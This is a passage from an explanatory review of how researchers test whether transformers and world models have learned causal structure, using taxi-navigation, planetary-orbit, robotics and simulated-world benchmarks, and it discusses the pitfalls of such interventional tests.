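Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that network's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They could read 99.6% of intersections from the activity with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activity to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network produced the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

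Beckmann and colleagues traced the failures to the network losing track of its position. Representations of different intersections overlap, and the signal for the current one weakens late in a ride if the destination is still far away. Only 0.1% of training positions came at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the destination, compared with 5.4% in the map-reconstruction test. The most severe detours also led to such positions. When they strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, success on those detours rose from 63% to 72%, so losing track of position explains some of the failures, though perhaps not all.

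Only 13% and 17% of intersections could be read that accurately from the two networks trained on shortest routes. Those networks probably collapsed because they lacked a map. The detour test correctly showed that all three networks gave wrong directions, but it couldn't distinguish a bad map from a good map that the network had trouble using.

### Orbits and the laws behind them

A planet's orbit can be predicted from its shape or from the forces that produce it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. The search found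 a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

This is evidence that the network had not organised its knowledge around Newton's law, but it is not an intervention test, because nobody changed a planet's motion and compared the network's prediction with the result.

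Part of the problem was the format of the network's data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the network had learned only poorly which positions were close together, because each coordinate was split into 7,000 separate tokens. They trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the forces almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100, it recovered the forces less well (about 0.9) and instead recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998). The network that could use 100 positions also made more accurate predictions.

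A push would separate a force-based model from one that only fits ellipses. Take a planet on a circular orbit, with its distance from the sun and its speed both equal to 1, and raise its speed by 10% without changing its direction. If a is half the length of the new orbit, Newton's laws give

1.1² = 2 − 1/a

so a is 1.27, and the planet will swing out to 2a − 1, or 1.53 times its original distance. A model that computes forces from the last two positions needs only two positions after the push to predict this. A model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix points from two different orbits. Its greater accuracy on undisturbed orbits would be no help. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect force-based networks to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they offer this as speculation.

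### Adding a causal component to a world model

Ding and colleagues tested whether world models could predict the effects of an intervention. They added CausalVAE, a component that passes a model's internal state through a learned causal graph, to eight world models. A simulator changed one variable, such as the position of one of three bodies attracting each other, and computed what happened next. The model then had to pick the true outcome from a set of candidates.

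On the three-body task, one model's success rate rose from 11% to 41%. Across all eight models, the average relative gain was 102.5%, and the average success rate rose from about 12% to 24%. Two models account for two-thirds of that rise. Across the four simulated environments, the score improved in 21 of 32 comparisons, fell in ten and stayed the same in one.

These gains are hard to attribute to the causal graph, because the models with the extra component also received labels from the simulator and were trained in three stages. In a separate experiment on one three-body model, the full method scored 31% and the original model 11.5%. The full method still scored 27.7% with the causal component bypassed, so most of that gain came from something else. In the main comparison, the same type of model with the component added scored only 15%, which suggests that training details matter a great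 deal.

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, proposes a fairer comparison in which structured and unstructured models get the same computing power and face interventions that neither saw in training. If the unstructured model did equally well, that would count against the idea that explicit structure is needed. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that both models should also have the same labels and training stages.

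### A ladder of evidence

Yu and colleagues arrange common tests of world models for robots and other agents into eight levels:

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look realistic? |
| L1 | Does it match what happened next in recorded data? |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? |
| L3 | Does it obey basic physics? |
| L4 | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? |
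| L5 | Does the model predict success and reward correctly? |
| L6 | Does it rank different ways of acting correctly? |
| L7 | Does using it lead to better decisions? |

A model can do well on the first four levels without responding correctly to actions, which makes L4 the threshold for an interventional claim. To test it, the experimenter returns the world to the same starting point, tries different actions and computes

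error = average distance between Φ(predicted future) and Φ(actual future)

where Φ picks out what matters for the task, such as the positions of objects and whether they touched.

Yu and colleagues surveyed about forty papers on using world models to train, test or plan for agents. The most common evidence was at L1 and L7. L1 requires no intervention, and success at L7 may come as much from the planner or the training data as from the world model. They found essentially no paper that measured what happens when a planner exploits a model's mistakes. Planners search for actions with good predicted results, and some of those predictions are good only because the model is wrong. If the plan a model rates highest has a predicted 95% chance of success but works 40% of the time, the exploitability gap is 55 percentage points.

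Levels L4 to L7 test only the effects of the agent's own actions. A robot's model could do well at L7 and still be wrong about what happens when a child shuts the valve. To support a claim about any variable, the tester has to repeat the L4 test with interventions on variables other than the agent's actions.

Recent benchmarks suggest that current models still do poorly on such questions. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds with many agents. Most of the models predict the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance, but nearly all predict its size less accurately than a guess of zero would. If the true effect is a rise of 10 and a model predicts a rise of 25, the direction is right, but the error is 15, while a guess of zero would be off by only 10. A model that forecasts well doesn't reliably predict the effects of interventions. GLM-5.3 was the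 best at forecasting quantities but was worse than another model, Sol, at predicting the direction of effects.

*ScratchWorld* (2026) checks predictions against the output of programs it runs, so the correct answers are exact. Seven models received the current state and an action, but not the program, and predicted the next state. Six of them gave the correct new value whenever they correctly identified a quantity that would change, so all their errors came from misjudging which quantities the action would affect. Hiding the program may explain some of these errors, since the current state doesn't always reveal the rules. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) reports that models used in robotics answer counterfactual questions with near-chance accuracy.

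### False passes and false failures

A network can pass the test from memory if its training data contained the test interventions or close copies. If so, its accuracy drops on new interventions of similar difficulty. Published benchmarks are especially at risk of this because their questions may end up in the training data of later models. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks hidden until the final evaluation and testing on new types of behaviour, not just slight variations on familiar ones.

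An intervention may also change more than the tester intended. If starting the pump by its usual switch also sends a signal to the valve, the valve will open even though the pump has no effect on it. The tester can detect this by starting the pump another way, such as wiring its motor directly to a battery. If the valve now stays shut, at least one of the two methods did something besides start the pump. The taxi detours had a similar fault, because they changed both the route and how familiar the conditions were. This fault became apparent when researchers restored the network's sense of position and it did better.

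The choice of variables can decide the result too. Suppose a robot's gripper pushes a cup, and Φ records only the gripper's position. A model that moves the gripper correctly but leaves the cup where it was would get a perfect score. Adding the cup's position to Φ would expose the error. If adding a reasonable variable changes the score a lot, that suggests the original set left out something important. Variables can also be too coarse. Adding ten motorcycles to a road has a different effect from adding ten lorries, so a model can't correctly predict the effect of "ten more vehicles" until the tester specifies which kind.

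Image-quality scores can hide the same error. In a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, a cup might cover 400. If the cup should have moved and the model leaves it in place, about 800 pixels are wrong, or 1.2% of the image. A score has this problem if it barely changes when someone replaces the predicted video with one for a different action. Yu and colleagues cite two benchmarks, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, in which the models with the best-looking videos were not reliably the most useful. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) cites another, World-in-World, in which a model's accuracy in following actions predicted task success far better than its pixel accuracy did. Zidan and colleagues add that a generated future can stay coherent and still be causally wrong when the actions are far from those in the training data.

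### What no finite test can exclude

Suppose the tester draws 300 of the 59,049 settings at random, and the network matches a simulator's exact answer on all of them. The tester can then be 95% confident that the network is wrong on fewer than 1% of settings, which still allows almost 600 errors. If the network fails on just one setting, 300 random draws have about a 0.5% chance of finding it. A planner may be more likely to find it if the error makes a bad plan look good.

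No finite set of tests can cover every value of a continuous variable such as temperature, so the tester has to assume that nothing unusual happens between the tested values. That assumption is reasonable for water warming from 40°C to 50°C but not for water near its boiling point.

A network could correctly predict the effect of every intervention and still be wrong about how a particular event would have gone if something had been different. It could also lack the separate mechanisms that the structural view requires.

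The result also applies only to the plant as it was during the test. If an engineer later installs a controller that starts the pump whenever the valve opens, the network's answer of 0.5 will be wrong, although it was right when the tester checked it.
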